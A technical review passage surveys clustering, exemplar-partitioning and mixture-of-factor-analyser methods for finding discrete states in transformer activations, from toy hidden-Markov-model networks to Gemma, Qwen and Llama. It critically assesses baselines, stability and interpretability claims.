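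A likely explanation is that an untrained transformer still gives each symbol its own random vector and carries it forward in the residual stream, so its clusters can group moments by the latest symbol. In the easy setting, that symbol usually identifies the state that produced it, and those states follow the machine's transition probabilities. K-means would then recover the transitions from the input even if the network had learned nothing.

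X also clustered the last four symbols directly, without a network. The error was 1.03 in the easy setting, far worse than with random labels. This result doesn't rule out the explanation, because clusters based on four symbols at once can depend on older symbols as much as on the latest one. Clustering the latest symbol alone would be a better test.

The medium setting provides the best evidence of learned structure. Training lowered the error in all five pairs of networks, by 0.049 on average (p = 0.009), but the untrained networks already achieved more than 60% of the improvement over shuffled labels. In the hard setting, the trained networks did no better than untrained ones or random labels, although their predictions were still close to the best possible. A network can therefore predict a four-state machine well without forming four usable clusters.

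X also tested how well past clusters predict the next one. In the easy setting, knowing the present cluster reduced the prediction error by 0.104, and knowing the previous one as well reduced it by only another 0.011. The medium setting showed the same pattern with smaller reductions, and the hard setting showed almost no reduction. Unlike the EEG sequences, the clusters in the easy setting nearly follow a simple Markov chain, as the machine itself does.

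### Swapping and replacing activation maps

Two further tests check whether the clusters matter for the model's predictions. In the swap test, X replaced an activation map with one from another sequence, taken from either the same cluster or a different one, and measured how much the prediction changed. The change was 0.009 for maps from the same cluster and 0.236 for maps from different clusters in the easy setting, 0.007 and 0.080 in the medium setting, and 0.001 and 0.003 in the hard setting.

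How much this adds depends on where the swap takes place. X labels the location resid_post_1. If layers are counted from zero, as is usual, this is the output of the second and last layer. Only the final conversion into predictions would then follow, so a swap would give one sequence the other's prediction. The test would show that maps in the same cluster lead to similar predictions, but not that any later computation uses the clusters.

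In the other test, X replaced a map with a cluster's template and compared the resulting prediction with the symbol probabilities of the state matched to that cluster. Lower numbers mean closer agreement.

| Setting | No replacement | Correct template | Wrong template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

In the easy and medium settings, only the correct template brings the prediction closer to the target. In the hard setting, the wrong template works almost as well, so the improvement depends little on which state the template represents. All four states also produce nearly the same symbols in that setting, which leaves little difference to detect.

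X's study is small, with one author, five seeds and models only 64 numbers wide. X gave k-means the correct number of states and used the true labels for the matching, but neither is available for normal text. After seeing the main results, he added the comparison of transitions with untrained networks and repeated the analysis with a second set of transition probabilities. In the repeat, the error again rose as the symbols became less informative. X concludes that the evidence supports neither literal discrete states nor any claim about large language models.

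### Why a discrete machine can produce continuous activations

Even a perfect observer usually can't know a hidden Markov model's state, only how likely each state is. Suppose a machine has two states, A and B, and at each step has a 90% chance of staying in its current state. State A shows red 80% of the time and blue otherwise, while B does the reverse. An observer who starts undecided gives A a probability of 0.5. After one red symbol, the probability that the machine will be in A at the next step is 0.74. A second red raises it to 0.84, and a blue after that lowers it to 0.55.

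The machine has only two states, but the observer's belief about which state it is in can take many values, and a network has to track that belief to predict well. K-means with K = 2 would divide these values into two clusters. This might be a useful summary, but beliefs of 0.55 and 0.84 would probably share a cluster even though they lead to different predictions.

The possible beliefs form a simplex, which is a line segment for two states, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and points inside represent mixtures. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) describes how Shai and colleagues (2024) found such shapes in the residual streams of transformers trained on hidden Markov models.

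The observer may never reach some of the corners. In X's machine, no state leads to the fourth with a probability above 0.25, so before seeing the next symbol, even a perfect predictor never considers the fourth state more than 25% likely. But the template-replacement test compares the model's output with what it should predict if it were certain of the state, which helps explain why the error stays well above zero even with the correct template. Uncertainty about the state also limits how accurate the clusters can be. In the easy setting, they matched the true state 49% of the time, while the best possible guess would have been right only 56% of the time.

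Clustering that ignores sign is a poor choice for beliefs about which state a machine is in. With two states, A and B, the possible beliefs form a line segment. If we centre the segment on its midpoint, certainty about A and certainty about B become exact opposites, and the method puts them in the same cluster. With three states represented by an equilateral triangle, the direction opposite "certainly A" points to the middle of the far side, where A is ruled out and B and C are equally likely, so ignoring sign would group those two beliefs as well.

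X tested whether a linear formula could read the exact beliefs from the activation maps. The formula explained 92% of the beliefs' variance in the easy setting, 85% in the medium one and 78% in the hard one. But formulas fitted to untrained networks were about equally accurate, and one fitted to the last four symbols was at least as good in every setting. Reading beliefs from a network's activations is therefore not enough to show that the network learned to represent them.

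### Looking for belief simplices in Gemma

Levinson searched for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, where nobody knows the true states. He started with the 16,384 dictionary directions of an SAE trained on one layer, and grouped them with a method that replaces each k-means template with a low-dimensional subspace. A subspace contains the negative of every vector in it, so this step ignores sign, as diametrical clustering does, but it uses planes or larger spaces instead of lines. For each group, he fitted a small neural network that describes activations as mixtures of a few extreme points, or corners. He kept 13 groups that seemed to have three or four corners.

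A triangle can appear without representing beliefs. If three SAE entries respond to different kinds of text, their activations can fill out a triangular shape even though each entry works alone. Levinson therefore tested whether a token's position in the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single entry in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior. As a null comparison, he made random groups of entries. Only three of them had shapes that met his criteria, and none of the three passed the prediction test. (The caption of his results table says that one did, but the table and the text show none.)

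Three null groups provide little evidence. If five of the 16 groups had passed for reasons unrelated to whether they were real, there would be a 29% chance that all three null groups failed. The comparison also favours the simplex, because a position in it combines information from several entries while the alternative uses only one. A formula that used all the entries in the group would be a fairer comparison.

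Levinson also pushed activations towards each corner and had another language model judge whether the text changed as expected. The most successful group scored 0.419 and seemed to separate third-person, first-person and second-person text. It had also passed the prediction test, but only near the corners. Its second-person corner was doubtful, since the judge could rarely recognise that kind of text even without intervention. The null groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358, which overlaps with the scores of most real groups.

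Levinson calls these results preliminary. In a small transformer trained on five known processes at once, his method had found a separate group for each process. For Gemma there is no known answer to check against, and he concludes that the next step is to build sets of natural text in which the supposed state of each passage can be labelled reliably.

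## Language-model tokens: a tree of clusters and a distance threshold

Researchers can cluster a language model's activations on ordinary text without knowing its true states, then check whether the members of each cluster have anything in common. In a 2026 forum post, one researcher describes doing this for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The post has not been peer reviewed, but it explains the procedure in enough detail to assess.

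### Splitting 64 clusters into 2,048

The researcher took documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, cut each to 512 tokens and recorded the residual stream at layer 20 for every token except the first. This gave nearly 25 million activation maps. The researcher built the clusters from a random million of them, after centring these over samples to remove the part they share and scaling each to length one.

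K-means first divided these maps into 64 clusters. It then ran five more rounds, splitting every cluster in two each time, which gave 64 × 2⁵ = 2,048 clusters. Finally, the researcher assigned each of the 25 million maps to the nearest of the 2,048 templates.

A tree lets readers choose the level of detail after clustering, but it doesn't show how many clusters the data contain. K-means will split any cluster in two, whether or not the division is meaningful. One cluster of nouns split into physical things and social or abstract ones, then into objects, spaces, groups and concepts. A cluster of verbs split less sensibly, with "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides.

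Many of the clusters group tokens by the current word and its role in the sentence. Several of the finest-grained ones contain the word "in", including separate clusters for its use after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence. The researcher also searched for passages whose consecutive tokens fell in a chosen series of clusters, such as "was" or "were", then a verb of founding or opening, then "in". All six series tried in this example gave coherent passages. This comes close to reading a text as a sequence of states, although a search by word and part of speech would probably find similar phrases without the model's activations.

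### How coherent are the clusters?

To measure coherence, the researcher had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare two sets of 20 text excerpts. One set held the 20 excerpts closest to a single cluster's template, and the other held one excerpt from each of 20 other clusters. Gemini had to pick the set that came from a single cluster, so guessing would score 50%. It was right about 97% of the time for the clusters, and about 79% of the time for the features of an SAE trained on the same layer.

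The researcher points out that the judge saw a much smaller fraction of the candidate excerpts for clusters than for SAE features. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidates, and the judge saw the closest 0.01%. Each of the 65,536 SAE features had about 39 candidates, so the judge saw the top half, including weak examples that are often hard to interpret. The problem remains at the finest level of the tree, where each of the 2,048 clusters has about 5,000 candidates and the top 20 are the closest 0.4%. Drawing excerpts at random from each cluster and feature would be fairer.

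A high score also doesn't show that the clusters are separate. Even in a smooth cloud of maps, the 20 maps nearest to any point would probably share a word or a topic. Repeating the test with randomly chosen maps as templates would show how much of the 97% comes from this.

The researcher then replaced activation maps with templates, as X did in his small transformers. Each new map kept the original's distance from the mean but had the template's direction. After a prompt ending in "import java", the unedited model continued with packages whose names begin with "java". It continued with "org" packages when given the template of a cluster of "org" tokens from similar lines of code. In the other example, the prompt broke off after "was", and the template for full stops at the ends of sentences made the model start a new sentence.

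These examples show that a template keeps information that later layers can use, but not that the cluster itself matters, since a single map from an "org" token might have worked just as well. The post gives no success rate over many replacements.

### A threshold that determines the number of clusters

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, sets a maximum distance within clusters instead of choosing the number of clusters, K. The method is a form of leader clustering, in which an item too far from every existing representative starts a new cluster and represents the items later assigned to it. Rumbelow calls the representative an exemplar and its cluster a region. Distance is one minus the cosine similarity.

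1. Take a sample of activation maps and compute a centre μ.
2. Subtract μ from each map, scale the result to length one and measure the distances between pairs of maps.
3. Choose a percentile p of these distances as the threshold.
4. Centre and scale each new map in the same way. If the nearest exemplar is within the threshold, add the map to that region. Otherwise, make it the exemplar of a new region.
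5. Stop when a whole batch, usually of 16,384 maps, creates no new region.

If the points 1, 2, 9 and 10 lie on a line and the threshold is 3, point 1 starts a region and 2 joins it, then 9 starts another and 10 joins that. This produces two clusters without the analyst having to specify that number.

A fixed exemplar represents each region. Rumbelow avoided using the running mean of the region's members instead because this often produced giant regions that absorbed most of the data. Averaging helps to explain this, because it cancels whatever the members don't share. If any two maps of some broad kind have a cosine similarity of 0.25, a new map of that kind has a similarity of 0.25 with a single exemplar but about 0.5 with the mean of many members. A region represented by its mean therefore accepts more maps as it grows, and its mean drifts towards the mean of all the data.

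At the 8th percentile, 8% of the sampled pairs are closer than the threshold. A lower percentile means a tighter threshold and more regions. The table compares Rumbelow's counts for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small model from Google, with a rough estimate for maps spread evenly in all directions.

| Percentile | Regions found | Estimate for evenly spread maps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 226 | 120 |
| 4 | 686 | 240 |
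| 2 | 2,037 | 480 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 1,900 |

The estimate assumes that each exemplar has a random 8% of the maps within its threshold, so K exemplars leave 0.92ᴷ of the maps uncovered. That share falls below one map in 16,384 at K = 117, which is roughly when the procedure would stop. Data with no clusters would therefore also give a definite number of regions. The real counts are higher, probably because activation space has dense and sparse areas. The dense areas supply most of the close pairs and so set the threshold, while maps in sparse areas have few neighbours within it and become exemplars of new regions. Random data with the same covariance as the real maps would be a better baseline than evenly spread maps.

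Percentiles also hide the clearest sign of natural clusters, which is a wide range of distance thresholds that all give the same regions. In the example with four points, every threshold between 1 and 7 gives the same two regions, which would be good evidence that the data have two clusters. Percentiles skip this range because no pair of points has a distance within it. Plotting the number of regions against the distance itself would show it.

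The same percentile can give very different counts elsewhere. At the 1st percentile, layer 12 of the base version of Gemma-2-2B had 20,295 regions. The count also depends on the kind of text. In layer 20 of the base model, with the threshold fixed at the 8th percentile for the Pile, Rumbelow found 42 regions for computer code, 54 for mathematics and 89 for chat. The method replaces a choice of K with an equally arbitrary choice of p, although p is easier to keep constant between layers.

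### Recognising concepts

*AxBench*, a benchmark from 2025, tests how well a method detects 500 concepts, such as references to debugging tools, in short texts. Rumbelow scored each text by the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and a region's template. For each concept, Rumbelow used 144 labelled texts to choose the best region, then tested that region on 72 new ones.

The best result was an average AUC of 0.937, with 5,796 regions. The strongest SAE baseline, which chooses one SAE feature per concept in the same way, scored 0.911. Supervised probes, which learn a new direction for each concept from the labelled texts, scored 0.946. However, a supervised classifier that only counts words scored 0.931. Vocabulary alone therefore identifies most of these concepts, so a high score on this benchmark is little evidence that a method has found anything beyond vocabulary.

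The advantage over the SAE depends on representing each region by the mean of its members, which Rumbelow computed after fixing the regions. Four of the five dictionaries in the table beat the SAE's 0.911 with means, but only the largest did with exemplars, and the dictionary that scored 0.937 with means fell to 0.832. This fits the earlier explanation, since a mean keeps what the members share while an exemplar also carries the details of one token. The May 2026 version of *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* reported 0.881 for the same percentile, below the SAE baseline, so the ranking depends on how the analysis is done.

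In an online comment on the method, Tyagi objects that choosing the best region for each concept shows only that one good region exists. The score also uses graded similarity, whereas region membership is binary. A concept might be spread over many regions, with happiness about sunshine in one and happiness about food in another. Either region could help separate happy texts from sad ones without containing all the happy texts.

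Rumbelow's own test with colours shows how this can happen. The prompts had the form "40 (blue) red" and covered every ordered pair of different colours from red, blue and yellow. At a coarse threshold, the method found three regions, one for each final colour. At the 18th percentile, it found seven regions, which matched the six colour pairs almost perfectly. It never found a region for a bracketed colour alone. Each map belongs to one region, determined by its strongest features. At the 10th percentile, there were 29 regions and they matched the colour pairs much less well, so even in this small test, choosing the right percentile requires already knowing the answer.

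A region label also discards a lot of information. Rumbelow trained classifiers to predict properties of a text, such as its topic, from the share of its tokens in each region. With 203 regions in layer 12, accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 95.9% for classifiers that used the activations directly. Rumbelow expresses this as 82% of full accuracy. If guessing would score 50%, the classifiers using regions achieve only about 62% of the improvement over guessing that the classifiers using activations achieve. With 20,295 regions, they reach 90.5% of full accuracy and, under the same assumption, about 80% of the improvement.

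When Rumbelow rebuilt each map as a non-negative multiple of its nearest region mean, the same 203 regions explained 53% of the variance. In EEG, four templates can explain 66% to 73%, but the comparison is loose because those figures cover only part of the signal. Still, a language model's tokens don't seem to reduce to a handful of states.

Rumbelow tested the method on 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each trained to give hints about a different secret word without saying it. The words were known, so the results could be checked against them. The maps came from two fixed formatting tokens at the start of each reply, so the secret word was never among the tokens sampled. Rumbelow looked for regions that contained maps from the trained version but none from the original model. To interpret a region, Rumbelow ranked every token in the vocabulary by how closely its embedding matched the region's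 mean.

In 17 of the 21 models, at least one new region had the secret word among its top four tokens. This is good evidence that some regions carry specific information. Picking out the right region is harder when the word is unknown. The count drops to 13 models if we consider only the two regions that had gained the most maps.

### Which regions survive a new order

The regions depend on the order in which the maps arrive. Suppose three points lie at 0, 2 and 5 on a line and the threshold is 3. If 0 arrives first, 2 joins it and 5 starts a second region. If 2 arrives first, the other two join it, forming a single region.

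Rumbelow measured this effect by building dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with the text in five different orders, at the 2nd, 4th and 8th percentiles. Rumbelow then used Hungarian matching to pair regions across every two dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their means. A region is stable if it is similar to its matches in the other dictionaries.

Rumbelow also proposed a way to predict stability from a single dictionary:

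D = log₁₀(|C|c²).

Here |C| is the number of members and c is the length of their average, which is 1 if they all point the same way. D compares the length of the members' sum with what random directions would give. The sum has squared length |C|²c². For random directions, this would be about |C|, so |C|c² would be about 1 and D about 0. A region with 100 members and c = 0.5 has a D of 1.4, while one with five members and c = 0.9 has a D of 0.6.

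The rank correlation between D and stability was about 0.68 at all three percentiles. Region size accounts for most of this correlation, since the logarithm of the member count alone gave correlations of 0.62 to 0.65. The 20% of regions with the highest D had an average matched similarity of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the 20% with the lowest D. A similarity of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees, so even the most stable regions change noticeably.

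The figures also lack a chance level for comparison. When a build stops, nearly every map has an exemplar within the threshold, whatever the order. A region in one dictionary will therefore usually have a fairly close neighbour in another, even if the boundaries between regions are arbitrary. Running the same comparison on covariance-matched random data would show whether 0.6, or even 0.8, is higher than this closeness alone would produce. D is useful for discarding unreliable regions, but a high value doesn't show that a region is a natural cluster.

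### Matching regions by shared prompts

Each exemplar comes from a known prompt, which gives a simple way to compare two models. Running the exemplar prompt of a region in model A through model B produces a map that falls in one of B's regions. Running that region's exemplar prompt through A produces a second map. The two regions match if the second map falls in the original region of A.

The procedure never compares coordinates between the models, so it works for models of different widths, and the arbitrary signs that Sweeney found in RMSNorm models can't affect it.

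Rumbelow applied it to Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the last token of 1,176 harmful requests and 1,176 harmless ones. At the layers where each model best separated the two kinds of request, 37 of Gemma's regions contained only harmful requests, and 25 of those completed the round trip. As a null comparison, Rumbelow randomly re-paired the prompts between the models but kept the regions unchanged. Over 2,000 attempts, this gave an average of 2.9 matches per attempt and never more than 11.

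The two models group many of the same requests together. But the re-pairing breaks every link between the prompts, including shared words, so the models may agree only about wording and topic. A stricter test would exchange only prompts with similar vocabulary. Agreement was higher for harmful regions: averaged over all pairs of layers, 44% of them matched, compared with 32% of all regions.

### Neural chunking

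In an earlier project, *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) searched for recurring states in a wider range of networks. They propose that patterns in a network's activity mirror regularities in its training data. They call a recurring pattern across many units a chunk, after the way people group items in memory. Their method for finding chunks depends on the network's size and the labels available.

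For small recurrent networks, they turn the activity into a series of discrete symbols and look for recurring strings. If labels are available, such as the word the network is processing, they average the activation maps that share a label. Without labels, they learn 2,000 templates that maximize each map's cosine similarity with its best-matching template. Spherical k-means has the same objective for unit-length maps, so this version is close to the clustering used for Qwen, but without the tree.

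Wu and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B and T5, which are transformers, and RWKV and Mamba, which carry information forward in a recurrent state. They found patterns that corresponded to concrete and abstract concepts, and imposing a pattern on a network changed how it generated the matching concept. The similar results across these different designs suggest that recurring patterns don't depend on attention.

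Averaging produces a template for any label, even a meaningless one, so a labelled template counts as evidence only if it detects the concept in new text. The unlabelled method can find patterns that nobody thought to label, but the researchers set the number of templates, which they varied from 500 to 8,000. No conclusion follows from the similarity between their 2,000 templates, the 2,048 clusters in Qwen and the 2,037 regions in one of Rumbelow's dictionaries, because researchers chose the first two numbers directly and the third indirectly, by setting a percentile.

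### Keeping opposite patterns apart

The tree, the distance threshold and the unlabelled form of chunking all use signed similarity, so they treat opposite patterns as different. This assumes that the model uses a pattern and its opposite for different purposes, which is reasonable for maps from a single network. But in the Qwen and Gemma analyses, the text used for centring affects which maps count as opposites.

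Signed clustering can also miss the relationship between opposite patterns. If singular and plural nouns lay at opposite ends of one axis, they would form separate clusters with nothing to connect them. To find such pairs, one could match each template with its most nearly opposite template and compare the results with those from covariance-matched random data. Neither the forum post nor Rumbelow reports this check.

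One could also make Rumbelow's method ignore sign by measuring distance as one minus the absolute cosine similarity, but the number of regions would be a poor guide to whether opposites belong together. In the earlier example of evenly spread maps at the 8th percentile, if the analyst recalculated the percentile with the new distance, each exemplar would still cover 8% of the maps and the count would stay near 117. With the original threshold, each exemplar would cover 16% and the count would fall to about 56, even though the data contained no meaningful opposites. The analyst would have to read the texts on both sides of each merged region, as Wieciech and colleagues did for signed SAE entries, where clear opposites were rare.

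## Llama and Gemma activations as overlapping Gaussian regions

A cluster label records which group an activation map belongs to, but not how the map differs from the rest of the group. Shafran and colleagues capture both with a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model that describes each region of activation space by a centre and a few axes along which the region's members vary. They fitted twelve such models, covering two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions per model.

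### A centre and ten axes

Within one region, the model describes an activation map as

x = μ + Wz + noise.

Here μ is the region's centre, the ten columns of W are its axes, and z holds the map's ten coordinates along them. The model assumes that the coordinates follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance 1. The noise is independent in each entry of the map, and its variances form the diagonal matrix Ψ, which is the same for every region. Each region is therefore a Gaussian cloud with covariance WWᵀ + Ψ, stretched along its own axes.

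Shafran and colleagues fit the model in three steps:

1. Run k-means on 4 million maps and use the resulting templates as the starting centres.
2. Give every region an equal share of the data, random axes and a noise variance of 1.
3. Adjust the centres, axes, noise and shares by gradient descent to raise the likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the training data.

Training on likelihood reduces the problem of dominant coordinates. Multiplying one coordinate by 100 can completely change the clusters in k-means, but it doesn't change the best-fitting regions in an MFA because the axes and the noise variance can grow to match. But the starting centres still come from k-means, so large coordinates can influence which solution the training reaches.

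The model assigns a map by computing the probability that it came from each region. The most probable region isn't always the one with the nearest centre. Suppose two regions have equal shares and a noise variance of 1. The first has its centre at (0, 0) and one axis, (3, 0), while the second has its centre at (5, 0) and the axis (0, 3). The map (3, 0) is closer to the second centre, but the first region has a variance of 10 along the first coordinate and the second only 1, so the model gives the first region a probability of 82%. Within that region, it estimates z as 0.9, which accounts for 2.7 of the map's offset of 3 from the centre, and it attributes the remaining 0.3 to noise.

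The assignment is soft in principle, but with thousands of coordinates it is usually close to all or nothing. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, a typical map's squared distance from its own region's centre is about 4,096 times the region's variance. If its squared distance from another region's centre is just 1% greater, the first region is about 800 million times more likely, assuming the two regions have equal shares and equal variance. Regions can therefore overlap even though nearly every map gets a single label.

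Shafran and colleagues note that when a map fits no region well, the model still assigns it to one, which gives a large reconstruction error. Such maps can be identified by their low likelihood in every region.

### Axes that can rotate as well as flip

A principal component is normally arbitrary only in sign, but the axes of a factor analyser are also arbitrary in direction. For example, the axes (2, 0) and (0, 1) give variances of 4 and 1 with no correlation. The axes (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71) give the same covariance, so both pairs fit any data equally well.

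Factor analysis can't determine the rotation of its axes because it assumes independent normal scores with equal variance, which form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. If Q is a rotation, (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WWᵀ, so the loadings W and WQ give the same covariance. ICA can choose a rotation because it looks for scores that are far from normal. Reversing axes is a special case of the same ambiguity. Ten axes have 1,024 possible sign settings, but describing all their rotations takes 45 angles.

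Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras (2020), in *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models*, propose a method for aligning the many plausible sets of axes that an analysis can generate for the same data. They first apply varimax, which rotates each set so that its entries tend to be either large or close to zero, and then reorder and reverse the axes to match a common reference. They also apply the method to mixtures of factor analysers.

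For the second step, they try every combination of signs and solve a matching problem for each, which they consider practical for up to about ten axes. That search is unnecessary because the total error is a sum over pairs of axes, so we can choose the best sign for each possible pair first. A single Hungarian matching on absolute inner products, as for independent components, then gives the same answer for any number of axes. Varimax is harder to justify for language models. It favours axes that involve few coordinates, which makes sense when each coordinate is a test score, but a single coordinate of the residual stream may mean little by itself.

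Another approach is to avoid interpreting individual axes. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analyzers with an Unknown Number of Components* (2017) suggests using quantities that a sign change doesn't affect, such as the covariance. Shafran and colleagues similarly treat the subspace spanned by a region's axes as the meaningful unit. Rotating the axes doesn't change the distances between maps' coordinates, so maps keep the same neighbours within the region.

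They also describe single axes, with a separate label for each end. For each end, GPT-5-mini read the 12 texts with the most extreme coordinates and judged whether they shared a meaning or a surface form, such as capital letters or punctuation. These labels are uncertain. Human annotators agreed only weakly with each other (average Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The labels also describe the particular rotation that training reached, and another run could give different axes for the same subspace.

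In one region of Llama's activation space, nearly all the activations come from the token "National". Moving an activation towards the region's centre made words such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum" more likely to come next. Moving it along one axis made "League" and "Football" more likely, and moving it along another did the same for "Commission" and "Congress". A k-means label would correspond only to the centre, not to these axes.

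### From 1,000 to 32,000 regions

Shafran and colleagues sampled 50 regions from each of the twelve models and classified them as narrow (one token or a fixed phrase) or broad (a theme, such as film genres). Human annotators agreed on all 29 regions in a test set, so this distinction is more reliable than the labels for axes. Raising K produced more narrow regions for both Llama and Gemma. The increase was large for Gemma, but most of Llama's regions were still broad at K = 32,000. More axes also separated texts by meaning as K grew, which makes sense if a one-word region can vary only in how texts use that word.

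Ten million maps from Wikipedia text were reconstructed to measure how much information the regions preserve. The table gives the average squared error per coordinate, which can be compared only within a row.

| Layer | k-means, K = 1,000 | k-means, K = 32,000 | MFA, K = 1,000 | MFA, K = 32,000 | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 6 | 1.530 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma, 18 | 7.629 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
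| Llama, 8 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Llama, 22 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

An MFA with 1,000 regions reconstructs the maps at least as well as k-means with 32,000 clusters. Adding ten coordinates to each label therefore improves reconstruction about as much as using 32 times as many clusters. The paper's text reports that SAEs had lower error in every setting, but its table shows that the MFA had lower error in Llama's layer 8 at every K and in Gemma's layer 18 at the largest K.

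The errors don't indicate a natural number of regions either. Shafran and colleagues describe diminishing returns above K = 8,000, but K grew eightfold in the step up to 8,000 and only fourfold in the next. In Gemma's layer 6, each doubling of K lowered the MFA's error by about 6.5% in the first step and 5.5% in the second, so the returns hardly diminished. The error levelled off more clearly in layer 18.

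The k-means error in layer 6 also fell by about 6% each time K doubled. In a smooth cloud with D dimensions, the k-means error is roughly proportional to K^(−2/D) once K is large, so a 6% fall corresponds to a D of a little over 20. A smooth cloud without clusters could therefore produce the same steady improvement.

The regions also depend on where training starts. The alternatives to k-means were centres at randomly chosen maps and centres at entirely random positions.

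| Starting centres | Training steps | Average distance between final centres |
|---|---|---|
| k-means templates | 28,008 | 108 |
| Randomly chosen maps | 26,136 | 144 |
| Random positions | 38,880 | 72 |

Starting from k-means gave the highest likelihood. Starting the centres at entirely random positions often led to poor solutions, with the centres all about equally far apart. These results show that the starting point matters, but not whether two runs started from k-means would find the same regions. Checking that would require matching the regions between runs.

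### Steering with larger and smaller regions

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether moving an activation towards a region's centre makes the model write about the region's theme. A language model rated the model's continuations of the prompt "I think that" for fluency and for how well they matched a description of the theme, and the final score combined the two ratings. For each region, they kept the intervention strength that worked best.

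The regions scored higher than SAE features and difference-in-means in most settings. In Gemma, the median score was roughly double, although the text was somewhat less fluent. The advantage may depend on the sample. In a preliminary test on 100 other items from Gemma's layer 18, centres averaged 0.24 and SAE features 0.195, each using the form of intervention that worked better for it. Centres worked best when the researchers moved the activation part of the way towards them. Adding the centre to the activation as if it were a direction lowered the average to 0.12, which supports treating a centre as a location.

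Raising K brought no consistent gain in steering. But steering scores can't determine K, because the test compares each region with its own description. If a region for emotions splits into one for happiness and one for surprise, the descriptions become more specific too, so the scores can stay the same even if 32,000 regions capture more than 1,000 do.

### Is one concept one region?

Shafran and colleagues linked each region to those with the nearest centres and found that neighbours tend to have related themes. In one neighbourhood, separate regions represent happiness, surprise and other emotions. The researchers show ten neighbourhoods in an appendix, five from each model, but examples can't establish how common such thematic groups are. A comparison with regions picked at random would show how much nearness contributes to the similarity in themes.

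If several regions make up one concept, a text can change region without changing concept. For example, a text that moves from happiness to surprise enters a new state at a finer level of detail but stays in the same state at a coarser one. Merging all neighbouring regions isn't a safe solution, because a region's nearest neighbours may not share its theme.

In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested how well a single region can represent a whole concept. They picked the MFA region most associated with each of six concepts, including animals, countries and days of the week. They sampled points from each region, used them to steer the model, and rated the output for relevance, fluency, variety and following the original instruction, with a combined score from 0 to 2.

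On Gemma-3-1B, the single MFA region averaged 1.40, compared with 0.99 for SAE features and 1.58 for one ordinary factor analyser. For days of the week, the region scored only 0.32 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the factor analyser scored 1.80, but between 1.34 and 1.55 on the three other models. The factor analyser had an advantage because it was fitted to examples of the concept, while the MFA learned its regions from general text.

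On Gemma-3-1B, the single region scored slightly below the factor analyser on variety (1.44 against 1.52) and further below it on relevance (1.37 against 1.64). If the regions were only too narrow, variety should have dropped most. A region learned from general text may therefore include material outside the concept as well as miss part of it.

### Comparing interpretability with SAEs

Shafran and colleagues report that 96% of an MFA's description of an activation map is interpretable, compared with 29% for an SAE. An MFA's description has two parts, the centre and the local offset, while an SAE's has one part for each active feature. The percentage is the total length of the parts that judges considered interpretable, divided by the total length of all the parts.

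The judges used different tests for SAE features and local offsets. For an SAE feature, a language model decided whether an existing description of the feature fitted the text. That description could be wrong even if the feature was meaningful. For a local offset, graduate students compared the map's ten nearest neighbours in the region with the ten farthest maps, and decided whether the near ones shared a concept that the far ones lacked. This test is easier because nearby maps will often share something anyway, as with the clusters in Qwen.

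Weighting by length also helps the MFA. If an interpretable centre has length 10 and a meaningless offset has length 3, the score is still 77%. K-means would score 100% on any map that fits its cluster's theme, because it describes each map with only one part. The measure also ignores whatever a method fails to reconstruct. The results support the claim that regions have recognisable themes, but the gap between 96% and 29% is not a fair estimate of how much more interpretable they are.

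### What the centres leave out

A stricter test examines which part of the description a model uses. The benchmark involves finding the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information, then changing it to see whether the model's answer changes as expected. One set of tasks concerns the continent, country or language associated with an entity, and another concerns the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Shafran and colleagues trained a mask to select the relevant parts of the MFA, then repeated the test on Gemma with only the centres available. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

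| Task in Gemma | SAE | Full MFA | Centres only | Best supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |

The full MFA beat the SAE on every task in both models, although in Llama it fell slightly behind PCA on multiple choice (70.5% against 74.3%). For this benchmark, the researchers trained small MFAs with 25 to 250 regions on the benchmark's own examples, instead of using the large MFAs described above, and reported results for the best settings.

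The centres alone preserve almost all the accuracy on continents, languages and countries, but not on multiple choice. There, the full MFA scored 36% to 44% between layers 6 and 16 and reached 80% at layer 17. With the centres alone, accuracy falls back to between 36% and 44%. The position of the answer is therefore encoded in the local offsets, or in the combination of region and offset.

A single factor analyser, which doesn't divide the activations into regions, matched the MFA on continents, languages and countries. The clusters preserve that information, but it doesn't require them. On multiple choice, the single factor analyser reached only 35% in both models. Neither the centres nor one shared set of axes is enough for that task, so the useful axes seem to differ between regions.

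The relative importance of centres and axes also varies between models. On Gemma-3-1B, Appapogu and colleagues got results almost as good by sampling in all directions around a concept's mean as by using learned axes. On their other models, leaving out the axes made the results much worse.

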